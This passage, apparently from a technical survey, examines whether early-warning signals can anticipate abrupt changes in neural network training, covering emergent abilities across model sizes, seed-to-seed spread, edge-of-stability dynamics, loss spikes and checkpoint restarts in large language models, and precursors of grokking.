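Other measures of fluctuation change at transitions within training. *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) reports an early peak in susceptibility, a measure of how strongly a system responds to small influences. The transition came sooner with larger learning rates and faded in larger models, which makes this signal a poor candidate for monitoring the largest ones.

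### The dispute over emergent abilities

Model size is a more natural control parameter than training steps. Developers can build a series of increasingly large models and see at what size an ability appears. In 2022 the results looked much like a series of tipping points. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They listed more than twenty such abilities and compared the pattern to a phase transition.

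GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic at small sizes and clearly above chance at 13 billion weights. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, did no better than guessing when shown one example. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause, but Google's PaLM, which had a similar design, later succeeded with 540 billion weights.

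Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has five tokens and scores a point only if all five are right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the answer is right with probability p⁵.

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
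|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 59% |
| 0.98 | 90% |

Some tests count an answer as correct only if every token in it is right. If an answer has five tokens and a model gets each one right independently with probability p, the score stays near zero for a long time as p rises steadily, then climbs steeply. A small test makes the climb look even sharper, because a model with p = 0.3 has a 78 percent chance of getting none of 100 questions right. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit on arithmetic problems, its improvement looked smooth. They also found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

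Wei and colleagues had already seen part of this: on six of the BIG-Bench tasks, the loss improved with model size while accuracy was still close to chance. They had also argued that scoring could not fully explain the jumps, because some appear on tests with a single right choice. They could not predict from the loss the size at which accuracy would rise sharply. A continuous score is still useful for forecasting because it can reveal progress that an exact-match score hides, and using it requires no theory of critical slowing down.

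Later work supports a position between the two. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends replacing exact-match scores with continuous ones, varying the prompts and searching for measures inside the network that move before the visible jump. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of score explains only some cases, since researchers have also found sharp changes in continuous scores, in the losses on individual examples and inside networks during single runs. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's text, such as word length and vocabulary, jump at the same point in training. Measures that jump together can show that the change is real, but none gives warning of the others.

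### Each size is a new system

Even if the jumps across model sizes are real, critical slowing down cannot be measured across them in the usual way, because there is no single trajectory whose recovery could slow. In the lake experiment, Carpenter and colleagues followed one lake while its food web changed. Developers normally start a larger model from new random weights, so it carries over no fluctuations from the smaller one. It also has more weights, so its set of state variables is different. A series of models of increasing size resembles a row of separate lakes with increasing inflows, each measured once.

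The nearest equivalent is the spread of results when developers train a model of the same size many times with different seeds. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator, and so determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Zhao and colleagues measured this spread on four tasks.

| Task | Models | Runs per setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 40-digit numbers after training on up to 35 digits | 1 to 12 layers, or 1 to 12 attention heads per layer | 200 | Separate groups of successes and failures at many sizes |
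| Count through a sequence of length 60 after training on up to 30 | 1 to 8 layers, or 1 to 16 heads per layer | 250 | No successes with one layer, and about 25 percent failures with two layers of eight heads |
| Answer multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Qwen2.5 with 0.5 or 1.5 billion weights | 80 for the smaller model | Two groups for the smaller model, one for the larger, with 10 percent MMLU training data |
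| Turn statements into questions | 3 to 6 layers | 80 | One group around 70 percent accuracy with 3 layers, but most runs at 100 percent and some at 0 with 6 layers |

Layers are the successive stages of a network. An attention head is part of a layer and weights earlier tokens by their relevance to the next prediction.

On the addition task, the most common result jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs rose gradually. A plot with one run per size could therefore show a sudden breakthrough or a smooth improvement, depending on the random seed. The runs also split into two groups on continuous scores, so the scoring rule did not create the split. The loss on ordinary training data, however, formed a single smooth group.

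The multiple-choice result is less striking than the test's name suggests. To avoid training large models from scratch, Zhao and colleagues randomised the last part of an existing model and trained it further on a mixture of news and test questions. The groups differed mainly in whether the model had learned to give its answer in the right format. One group scored near zero and the other scored at least 25 percent, the score expected from random guessing on four-choice questions.

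The three-weight network above shows how a gradual change can produce this pattern. At a weight decay of 0.1, it learns the skill only if its weights start above about 0.10. At 0.3, they must start above about 0.31. If the starting weights are random, increasing the weight decay steadily lowers the share of runs that succeed, although each run either learns the skill or fails.

### What the spread could warn of

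Repeated runs can reveal an ability at a size where most runs still lack it. The table gives the chance that at least one run succeeds.

| Share of runs that would succeed | One run | Ten runs | 80 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 55% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 98% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

A developer who trained 80 small models and found that four could do something dangerous would have good reason to expect a larger model to be able to do it too. The variance across runs gives the same information, since it is largest when half the runs succeed.

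However, the spread does not predict when successful runs first appear. On the addition task, they appeared abruptly at three layers or at two heads per layer, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as the minimum size that can learn the task. Every run below that size failed, so there was no second group to detect. On the counting task, wider models succeeded less often over a range of sizes, so a growing share of successes will not necessarily keep growing.

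Two groups of results may not mean two stable states either, because some of the failed runs may not have learned the skill yet. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds each. One task was to continue a repeated list of numbers. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, while some smaller models never did. The skill appeared at different times in different runs, and earlier on average in larger models.

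If a skill has the same chance of appearing at every training step and takes 200,000 steps to appear on average, 51 percent of models will have it when training ends at step 143,000, as it does for Pythia. If it takes 50,000 steps on average, 94 percent will. The models would fall into two groups at the end of training, although all of them would eventually learn the skill if training continued. Zhao and colleagues trained their models on the synthetic tasks until the models had converged on the training data. This makes a random wait a less likely explanation for their results but does not exclude it, because a run can still generalise much later, as in grokking, unless its learning rate is close to zero. Continuing to train the failed runs at a constant learning rate would help settle the question.

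Baherwani and colleagues also copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint saved just after a skill appeared into the one saved just before. This restored much of the missing performance, so the patterns were part of the cause. But after the first 512 steps, the checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, and the probability of the right answer jumped between one checkpoint and the next, so they could not show any slowing within those 1,000 steps.

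The random timing matters for forecasting because one run may not represent the next. A 2025 study by van der Wal and colleagues, cited by Barez and colleagues, found that abilities generally emerged at similar stages across seeds, though some runs differed substantially. This may be compatible with the random timing Baherwani and colleagues found, because they tracked single examples, while a benchmark score averages over many.

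### How short the real series is

Few developers can train 80 copies of a large model. Zhao and colleagues needed up to two hours on one processor for each counting run and up to six for each addition run. They note that researchers usually plot a single run at each size because many runs are too expensive for large models.

There are also few model sizes to compare. When Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3, OpenAI offered it in four sizes: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion weights. The largest is 26 times the size of the next, so an ability that developed gradually anywhere between those two would have looked like a jump.

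The series of record-setting models in recent years is almost as sparse. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, its Capabilities Index. Its pages *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put the record at 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. With a window of two models, these four scores give three values of any indicator, and three unrelated values would rise in order by chance one time in six.

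Adding the record-holders in between would not help much. A new record every two months would give 22 models over the whole period, enough for only two non-overlapping windows of 11. Each window would estimate the variance with a typical error of about 45 percent. Successive models also differ in their data and training methods, not just in size. Each score comes from a finished model, so the scatter around the trend measures differences between products rather than how any system recovers from a disturbance.

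An index that averages many abilities could also hide abrupt changes in individual abilities. If 100 abilities each appear suddenly but at different model sizes, the average rises in 100 small steps and looks smooth.

### Attempts to forecast abilities

Nobody appears to have published a test of variance, autocorrelation or recovery rate as an early-warning signal across a series of models of growing size. *Large Language Models and the Critical Brain Hypothesis*, a self-described speculative essay, compares grokking with critical slowing down and outlines possible tests. *Early Warning Signals for Capabilities During Training* argues for monitoring AI training as engineers monitor the steel of nuclear reactor vessels, which radiation gradually makes brittle. The engineers have the advantage of knowing which property of the steel is deteriorating and being able to measure it.

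Barez and colleagues say that nearly all the evidence for early warnings inside networks is retrospective. Researchers usually study the finished model, work out which internal change mattered and then look for that change in copies saved earlier in training. This method leaves the false-alarm rate unknown, as does searching for signals before known lake collapses.

*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) comes closer to a real forecast. It concerns induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence. The forecast uses an equation for how quickly the mechanism forms, with constants fixed before anyone measured the test models. A version that takes less compute used one attention measurement at step 512, after 0.36 percent of training, when none of the models yet had the ability. The paper reports that this version succeeded in all six cases. The models also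 scored below chance on multiple-choice tests before the ability appeared, which could serve as a warning, but an experiment on whether this was part of the cause was inconclusive. The advance forecasts cover only induction, which earlier researchers had studied in detail, and a developer worried about an unknown ability would not know which equation to fit.

In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues tested a way to predict the abilities of larger models from smaller ones. According to Barez and colleagues, Snell's team gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear in less capable models than it otherwise would. They measured how this shift depended on the amount of extra training data, and used the relationship to predict whether models that used up to four times as much computing power would have the ability without extra training. The method resembles measuring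 how large a push a lake needs to turn green, because a model that needs only a little extra training is probably close to acquiring the ability without it. It doesn't need a long record, since each small model provides a measurement, but the developer has to know which ability to test for.

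## Loss spikes and the edge of stability in neural network training

Curvature is the most promising driver in training, and theory gives the exact curvature at which training becomes unstable. Lake managers have no such formula for their lakes' thresholds.

### How large steps make the weights alternate

Without noise, a training step multiplies a weight's distance u from the minimum by 1 − ηc, where c is the curvature and η the learning rate. Suppose η = 0.01. If c = 50, each step halves the distance. If c = 100, one step lands exactly on the minimum. If c = 180, the step overshoots, and the weight lands on the other side at 80 percent of its original distance. The next step brings it back to the first side at 64 percent. If c = 210, it lands at 110 percent, every jump is longer than the last, and training diverges. The limit is ηc = 2, or

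c = 2/η

which is 200 here. This is a flip bifurcation, like the one that made the harvested population alternate between high and low years. At a fold the equilibrium disappears, but here the minimum still exists and the steps have become too long to settle into it.

If the kicks from random batches have variance K, one step turns the variance V of u into (1 − ηc)²V + K, and V stops changing when

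V = K/(1 − (1 − ηc)²)

The lag-1 autocorrelation is 1 − ηc, which can be negative. The table uses η = 0.01.

| Curvature c | Variance, as a multiple of K | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Autocorrelation, measuring every ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 180 | 2.8 | −0.8 | 0.11 |
| 198 | 25 | −0.98 | 0.82 |

As c approaches 200, recovery slows and variance grows, much as in a lake near its fold, but autocorrelation falls towards −1 instead of rising towards +1. A researcher who looked only for rising autocorrelation would miss the approaching instability or think that training was becoming more stable.

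The last column shows that a training log could easily miss the difference between a minimum that is flattening out (c = 2) and one about to become unstable (c = 198), because the changes of sign cancel over ten steps. The loss doesn't show the difference either, because it depends on u² and is the same on both sides of the minimum. The loss's lag-1 autocorrelation at c = 198 is +0.96. The gradient changes sign with u, so comparing the gradients of consecutive steps would reveal the alternation.

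### Sharpness climbs to the limit and stays there

The sharpness of a network's loss is its largest curvature in any direction, so it is the first curvature to reach 2/η, where η is the learning rate. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) tracked the sharpness during full-batch training, which uses every training example at each step and so has no batch noise. They trained a small network on 5,000 images with a learning rate of 0.01, which puts the limit at 200. When the sharpness reached 200, the weights began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, a little further each time. About 215 steps later, the loss spiked. It then resumed falling, with small ups and downs, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. The researchers found the same pattern in many kinds of network, including a language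 model, and called this regime the edge of stability.

Developers could avoid the edge of stability by using a very low learning rate, but training would take many more steps. In one standard image network, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to about 2,228 when training moved in tiny steps. Training at a learning rate low enough to stay stable throughout would have taken at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 at a learning rate of 0.16.

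Sharpness does not always rise during training. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained the same small image network with ten optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates, at learning rates from one ten-millionth to 1. At the lowest rates the sharpness ended below its starting value, at middling rates it could end higher, and at high rates it settled at a limit that depended on the optimiser. In runs close to that limit, consecutive gradients quickly stopped pointing the same way, as expected if the weights had begun to alternate. Because the study compared runs at different learning rates, it doesn't show how many steps of warning the gradients would give within one run.

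Research on early-warning signals usually lacks a known threshold, a parameter that drifts towards it and a measurable precursor. The edge of stability provides all three. But a network that spends most of its training at the threshold also recovers slowly from perturbations for most of its training. An alarm based on slow recovery would go off early and stay on, so it could not identify the step at which the loss will spike.

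### Why training does not diverge

The one-weight calculation assumes that the curvature is constant. In a real network it changes as the weights move, and Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, showed that large swings reduce it. Let x be the displacement along the sharpest direction and y the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. In simplified form, each step changes them to

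x → −(1 + ηy)x

y → y + η(α − βx²/2)

Here α is the rate at which ordinary training raises the sharpness, and β measures how strongly the swings lower it. While the swings are small, the sharpness rises steadily. Once it passes the limit, the swings grow. When their size exceeds √(2α/β), the sharpness starts to fall, and when it drops below the limit, the swings shrink and the cycle begins again. Damian and colleagues point out that these are the equations of a classic predator-prey model, with the swings as the predators and the sharpness as the prey.

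With η = 0.01 and a sharpness of 202, the swings grow by 2 percent per step, so they double about every 35 steps. The equations imply that swings starting at a tenth of √(2α/β) reach about 2.5 times √(2α/β) before they shrink.

Unlike a lake past its fold, gradient descent can correct itself after crossing the stability threshold 2/η, where η is the learning rate. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) analyses the alternation seen in training as a bifurcation. In simple two-layer networks, the alternation appears continuously just past the threshold, like the small cycles that follow a supercritical Hopf bifurcation, so crossing 2/η need not cause a large jump.

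Because the swings repeatedly raise and lower the loss, a rising loss at the edge of stability doesn't always mean training is going wrong. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) derives an equation for the path of the weights with the swings averaged out. The loss along this smoothed path falls steadily, and the measured loss is that value plus a contribution from the swings. The derivation is informal and covers only full-batch training, but the equation accurately predicted the smoothed loss curves of several practical networks.

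### Random batches, momentum and Adam

Most developers train on random batches, which makes the sharpness level off below 2/η. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev and Beneventano, 2024) explains why. Each step follows the loss of one batch, so stability depends on the curvature of that loss along its own gradient. The average of this curvature, which the paper calls batch sharpness, settles at 2/η in its image networks whatever the batch size. The ordinary sharpness settles lower, especially with small batches. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives a formula in which the gap between the ordinary sharpness and 2/η is proportional to the variance of the batch noise. That variance is inversely proportional to batch size, so halving the batch doubles the gap if nothing else changes.

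Random batches also make the weights oscillate when training is far from the edge of stability. Andreyev and Beneventano distinguish these oscillations from those at the edge by raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch. Oscillations caused only by noise grow a little and settle again, but if training is at the limit set by curvature, the weights move rapidly away, which researchers call a catapult. Developers can run this test on a copy of the model.

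Catapults also happen without any change in settings, when several unusually sharp batches occur in a row. Knowing the threshold is therefore not enough to predict when the loss will jump.

The limit also depends on the optimiser. With momentum, each step carries over a fraction β of the previous one, and the full-batch limit becomes 2(1 + β)/η. For β = 0.9 and η = 0.01, that is 380, compared with 200 without momentum. With Nesterov momentum, a variant, the limit for the same values is about 136. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) reports that, with random batches, the effect of momentum depends strongly on batch size, so developers cannot simply use the full-batch formulas.

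Language models usually train with Adam or a close relative. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical recent size of that weight's gradient, which rescales the curvature. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) found that the rescaled sharpness settles at about 38/η in full-batch training with the usual settings. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that the ordinary sharpness can keep rising while this happens, so comparing it with 2/η would not show whether training is at the edge of stability.

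*Adam at the Edge of Stability* (Fong and Yang, 2026) found that even the rescaled sharpness sometimes stays far above its supposed limit without trouble, because the sharpest directions may carry almost no gradient. Another negative feedback keeps the curvature along the direction in which Adam moves much closer to the limit. When Adam overshoots, the gradients grow and it takes shorter steps, and in calm periods the gradients shrink and it takes longer ones. Fong and Yang also found that, as predicted, consecutive gradients pointed in nearly opposite directions in networks up to the size of GPT-2 medium, an early language model.

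### Loss spikes in large language models

A loss spike is a sudden, sharp rise in the training loss. Some spikes fade within a few steps, and others ruin the model. *ZClip* (2025) describes a 540-billion-weight model whose developers saw more than 20 spikes and had to return to a saved copy and skip several hundred batches each time. Dealing with spikes in another model with 65 billion weights took 30 extra days.

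In 2023 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues reproduced loss spikes in small models by using unusually high learning rates, so that spikes could be studied with much less compute. They looked at two sets of logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Attention logits score how relevant earlier tokens are, and output logits score the candidates for the next token. Training can become unstable if either set grows too large. To address this for attention logits, they normalised the vectors from which the model computes them, a method researchers still use.

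**Curvature and Adam's step size.** *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) links spikes to the stability limit, the highest curvature at which training stays stable. Adam divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. At the usual setting, this average falls by 0.1 percent per step when the gradients are tiny, so after about 1,400 such steps Adam's step size doubles and the stability limit halves. In a language model with about 10 million weights, the average fell this way before each of seven spikes. The spikes came only after the curvature along the gradient had stayed above the limit for a while. Giving the average a shorter memory reduced the spikes.

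This mechanism is more like a slow approach to a threshold than most spikes are, and a developer can track the average as it declines. But according to the paper, noise from random batches makes it hard to predict exactly when a spike will come.

Unusual text can trigger a loss spike but does not fully explain it. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) found in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* that ignoring the 0.2 percent of tokens with the highest loss removed the visible spikes, although the models then learned more slowly. Skipping the batches that set off spikes only postponed the next ones. They also note that PaLM's developers could not reproduce spikes by replaying the same batches from different saved copies of the model, so the model's state matters as well as the text.

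**Rounding errors.** Chen and colleagues mainly studied what they call time-bomb spikes, in which a run looks healthy for most of training and then deteriorates permanently. The Adam optimizer makes all the output logits drift in the same direction. This would be harmless in exact arithmetic, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. But developers usually compute with 16-bit numbers, whose rounding errors grow with the size of the number. In one common format, 1.00 and 1.01 are distinct, but 100.0 and 100.2 are stored as the same number. If those were the logits of two tokens, the model would treat the tokens as equally likely, when one should be 22 percent more likely than the other.

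To test this explanation, Chen and colleagues trained models with 28 million weights at three levels of precision in the output layer. The least precise runs failed first and the intermediate ones later, while those with 32-bit numbers stayed stable for all five random seeds. Using 32-bit numbers in that layer is therefore one remedy, but it is slow and takes more memory. Three others also worked: penalising large logits, subtracting the logits' average drift after each step, and turning off Adam's rescaling for that layer alone. They warn that their small models and high learning rates may not represent spikes in larger models.

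### How early the signals appear

Developers usually monitor the gradient norm, which measures the overall size of the gradient. *SPAM* (2025) found that sudden jumps in the gradient coincide with bumps in the loss, so they give little advance warning. The report on *K2-Horizon* (2026), six open language models with up to 375 billion weights from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, estimated how the chance of a spike depended on the gradient norm over the preceding 100 steps. Only the last ten steps clearly helped predict a spike. In the first phase of training, the odds of a spike were 1.9 times as high when the gradient norm over those ten steps was one standard deviation above normal. The K2 team suspects that even this rise in the gradient norm may be part of the spike.

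The signal is also weak given how rare spikes are. That phase had 267 spikes in 210,000 steps, about one per 800 steps, and the true rate is lower because the team repeated some steps after restarts. A gradient norm three standard deviations above normal would multiply the odds of a spike by about 7, but the chance of one beginning at the next step would still be below 1 percent. Stopping the run at every such signal would waste far more training time than the spikes do.

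Other measurements give earlier warning of particular failures. Chen and colleagues found that the rounding error in the output layer grew by orders of magnitude before each time-bomb failure. Two larger models had almost identical loss curves for most of training, although one later failed, so the loss gave no early warning. Logit size alone would have raised false alarms, because it also grew in the 32-bit runs that stayed stable.

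*Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training* (2025) cites earlier work that predicted instability from the largest attention logits, but argues that a rise in any such single number can mean either healthy learning or approaching failure. *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics* (2026) proposes a newer measure, which tracks how strongly the training rule can amplify small disturbances. In one small network, it was 5 to 50 times higher than normal while the loss was spiking, so it measures how severe a spike is but may not predict one in advance.

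Reinforcement learning fails differently and has a different warning signal. The software that generates a model's answers and the software that trains it can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) found that this discrepancy became abnormal while the gradient norm still looked normal. In the clearest example, the researchers had deliberately distorted the training, so it is unclear how often the signal comes first in ordinary runs.

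### Restarting from a checkpoint

A warning of ten steps is too short for a person to act on, but software can respond to a spike within a single step, without needing to predict it. Many developers clip gradients, which means shrinking any that exceed a set limit. *ZClip* adjusts that limit based on recent gradients, and *SPAM* resets Adam's running averages, because one huge gradient can distort them for many later steps. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a 300-billion-weight model, describes skipping the affected update and putting the data back into the queue. If the spike persists, the software lowers the learning rate for that step.

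When a loss spike derails training, developers can return to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the optimiser's state. The K2 team saved one about every 250 steps. Every 30 minutes, a monitor checked for ten consecutive steps of high loss, including at least one very high value, and if it found them, it restarted the run from the last checkpoint before the trouble. The K2 team usually lost a few hundred steps, whereas a lake manager who missed a warning might need to cut phosphorus for decades.

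Some training failures last unless the run is restarted. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes jumps in the loss that its models did not recover from, however long training continued. A much lower learning rate prevented the jumps but slowed training and left a higher final loss. These failures look more like critical transitions than the bumps at the edge of stability do, although the paper doesn't show that the models had moved to a second stable state.

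A restart can also return the model to a state from which the loss soon spikes again. Near step 199,555, the loss of the largest K2-Horizon model jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team restarted it from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked within the next few steps. Restarting from step 196,000 got the run past that point, but the spikes soon returned. Software restarted the run from step 200,500 more than forty times before it went back to step 200,000 and the run could continue.

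These repeats suggest that at step 199,500 the model was already heading for a spike that happened at least 38 steps later. Since the gradient norm generally carried no information more than ten steps ahead, the weights or the optimiser's state may contain an earlier warning. Developers could look for it by restarting from progressively earlier checkpoints until the spike stops recurring, then comparing the last checkpoint that avoids the spike with the first that leads to it.

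If the output logits have drifted upward for the whole run, going back 250 steps barely reduces them, and the failure will return unless the developers also remove its cause. Lowering the learning rate may help with curvature-driven spikes, because it raises the limit of 2/η. The K2 team's results are consistent with this. In the one model whose learning rate fell steadily, 91 percent of the spikes came in the first 40 percent of training, compared with 43 to 67 percent in the runs that kept the rate constant. The team considers the constant rate a likely reason for the difference, but the model with the falling rate was also by far the smallest.

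Restarts complicate research on warning signals because they remove failures from the finished model's training history. In the first phase of the largest K2-Horizon run, 69 percent of the spikes happened during stretches of training that the team later discarded. A researcher who studied only the steps that led to the final model would miss most of the spikes that a warning signal is supposed to predict.

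## Signals before sudden generalisation in training

A loss spike is visible as soon as it happens, but other abrupt changes barely affect the training loss. The best-known is grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only later suddenly generalises, answering correctly on examples it has never seen. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) repeated the standard experiment in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*. They trained a small, one-layer version of the transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to add two numbers modulo 97. (The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 97, so 60 and 50 give 13.) The network trained on a fifth of the 9,409 possible pairs and got all of those right after about 500 steps. On the other pairs it did no better than guessing for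 thousands of steps, and then its accuracy rose to almost 100 percent. The rise came at step 14,360 on average over ten runs.

After step 500 the training examples have little effect on the network's weights, but weight decay still favours solutions that give the same answers with smaller weights. Researchers can work out how the finished network solves the task and trace that solution back through training, but a general warning would have to come from fluctuations, recovery or curvature, which they can measure without knowing the solution.

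### Swapping the order of two steps

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, looked for a signal in the curvature of the loss. The method starts from a copy of the network and two random batches of training data, A and B. It takes one step on A and then one on B, goes back to the same starting weights, and takes the steps in the opposite order. The commutator defect is the distance between the two end points, scaled by the sizes of the steps:

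D = |θ_AB − θ_BA| / (|ηg_A| × |ηg_B|)

Here θ_AB is the weights after A then B, and θ_BA is the weights after B then A. g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two batches at the starting weights, η is the size of the trial step, and the vertical bars mean the length of a vector.

If the loss were a plane, the order of the two steps would make no difference and D would be zero. On a curved surface, the first step changes the gradient that the second step follows. For small steps, the gap between the end points is about η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B), where H_A and H_B are the curvatures of the loss on the two batches.

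Xu tested the defect on two tasks. In SCAN, a network with about 1.5 million weights learned from 2,048 examples to turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In Dyck, a network with about 150,000 weights learned from 50 strings of brackets to count how many brackets were still open at each point. Xu measured the defect every 100 to 500 steps and took the median over five pairs of batches. Xu dated the signal to the first step where this median exceeded both 20 and ten times its starting level, and counted a network as generalising once it scored at least 98 percent on unseen examples in three tests in a row.

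On SCAN, 12 of 13 runs generalised. The signal appeared before generalisation in 11 of them and did not appear in the other. On Dyck, 15 of 16 runs generalised, and Xu's table of individual runs shows that the signal came first in all 15. The table below gives seven of the SCAN runs.

| Learning rate | Signal began at step | Network generalised at step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 3,000 | 115,000 |
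| 0.00005 | 2,000 | 27,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 7,200 |
| 0.0005 | 1,500 | 16,000 |
| 0.0005 | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| 0.0005 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| 0.001 | no signal | 2,500 |

Across the 11 SCAN runs with a signal, Xu fitted the formula

lead time = 0.149 × t^1.18

where t is the step at which the network generalised. The fit explains 99 percent of the variation in lead time. In the slowest run the signal came 2.6 percent of the way to generalisation, which Xu describes as a 97.4 percent advance warning window.

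### Whether the defect forecasts anything

The tenfold rise and the floor of 20 come from Xu's earlier study of modular arithmetic, and Xu did not tune the rule to these tasks. This is better practice than in most searches for warnings in old records.

The close fit is less impressive than it looks, because the lead time is the generalisation step minus the step at which the signal began. If the signal always began at step 1,000, the lead time would be 1,000 steps for a run that generalised at step 2,000 and 114,000 steps for one that generalised at step 115,000. A power law through those two points has an exponent of 1.17, so an exponent above 1 can arise even if the signal has no link to the timing of generalisation. The formula also fails for runs longer than about 39,000 steps, where it gives a lead time longer than the run itself.

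A developer would need to use the signal to predict when a network will generalise. Two SCAN runs with the same learning rate both gave the signal at step 1,500, but one generalised at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. A developer who sees the signal 2.6 percent of the way through a run can't tell whether the network will generalise soon or take ten times as long.

The lead time also depends on what counts as generalising. For one Dyck run, it is 2,700 steps under the rule of three tests at 98 percent. In a second analysis, Xu used the first test above 95 percent, and the lead for the same settings and random seed is 400 steps. In another Dyck run, at the highest learning rate, accuracy first passed 98 percent at step 900, when the signal began, but then swung up and down, much like a flickering lake, until it settled at step 11,900. Xu records a lead time of 11,000 steps for this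 run, but it would be zero if measured to the first time accuracy passed 98 percent.

It is also unclear whether the signal stays low in networks that never generalise. Xu reports no false positives in six control runs without weight decay, but this means only that none of the six generalised, not that the defect stayed low. In the earlier arithmetic study, curvature grew 30- to 50-fold in runs that did not generalise. If the defect grew as much, those runs would have met the tenfold part of the rule. Because the controls also had different weight decay from the other runs, a developer could have separated the two groups by reading the settings.

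The formula gives a further reason to expect false alarms. The defect is roughly the curvature divided by the size of the gradient, and gradients shrink once a network has memorised its data. Take a single weight u, and suppose that the loss on batch A is lowest at u = −0.05 and the loss on batch B at u = 0.05, with constant curvature. Then

D = 0.1 / (|u + 0.05| × |u − 0.05|)

As the weight falls from 1 to 0.3, D rises more than tenfold, from 0.10 to 1.14, although the curvature does not change. Part of Xu's signal may therefore mark the end of memorisation, which by definition comes before generalisation in grokking.

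Xu also tried to show that the defect helps cause generalisation, by retraining networks with interventions that raised or lowered it. On Dyck, pushing the weights once in the direction that raises the defect cut the time to generalise from about 2,900 steps to 1,500. The same kind of push stopped the SCAN network from generalising within its training budget. Repeatedly adding small amounts of noise sped up generalisation on both tasks. On SCAN, the network with added noise generalised at about step 8,500, compared with 9,500 to 17,500 for ordinary runs. Xu calls this 32 percent faster than the quickest ordinary run, but these figures give 11 percent. In modular arithmetic, raising the defect had no effect.

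Xu lowered the defect by removing or penalising the part of the gradient that pointed away from the main directions in which the weights had been moving, and this delayed or prevented generalisation on all three tasks. The result is weak evidence about the defect in particular, because removing part of the gradient would probably slow almost any learning.

### Signals that arrive with the jump

Truong and colleagues tracked how many directions a network uses to represent its inputs. For each input, the layer before the output produces 128 numbers, which vary from one input to the next. If p_k is the share of the total variance along the k-th independent direction, then

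normalised spectral entropy = −(sum of p_k ln p_k) / ln 128

Normalised spectral entropy is 1 if the variance is spread evenly over all 128 directions and 0 if it lies along one. During the addition experiment it fell from about 0.78 to 0.61, equivalent to going from 44 equally used directions to 19.

In all ten runs, the entropy dropped by more than 0.05 within five measurements before the network generalised, on average 1,020 steps ahead. That is about 7 percent of the run, so this signal comes later than Xu's but is more closely tied to the event. On a harder task, combining permutations of five objects, the same test detected the drop in advance in only 5 of 10 runs.

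The alarm level that Truong and colleagues propose, 0.609, is less useful. It is the average entropy at the moment of generalisation, so many networks should generalise before they reach it. In a repeat with five runs, three generalised with the entropy still above 0.609. The team also fitted a formula to forecast the time left until generalisation, and the forecasts had a 95 percent range of about 6,000 steps either way. Their reported average error of about 4 percent is for forecasts made one step before generalisation.

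Truong and colleagues describe their formula as consistent with critical slowing down, but it implies that the entropy changes faster as the jump approaches. The remaining time is proportional to the entropy's distance from the alarm level, raised to the power 1.65, so when that distance halves, the remaining time falls to about a third. They did not disturb the network and time its recovery, so their results don't show whether recovery slowed.

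Entropy collapse was a clear false alarm in a simpler type of network without attention. The network memorised a similar addition task and its entropy fell to 0.15, but it still had not generalised after 80,000 steps.

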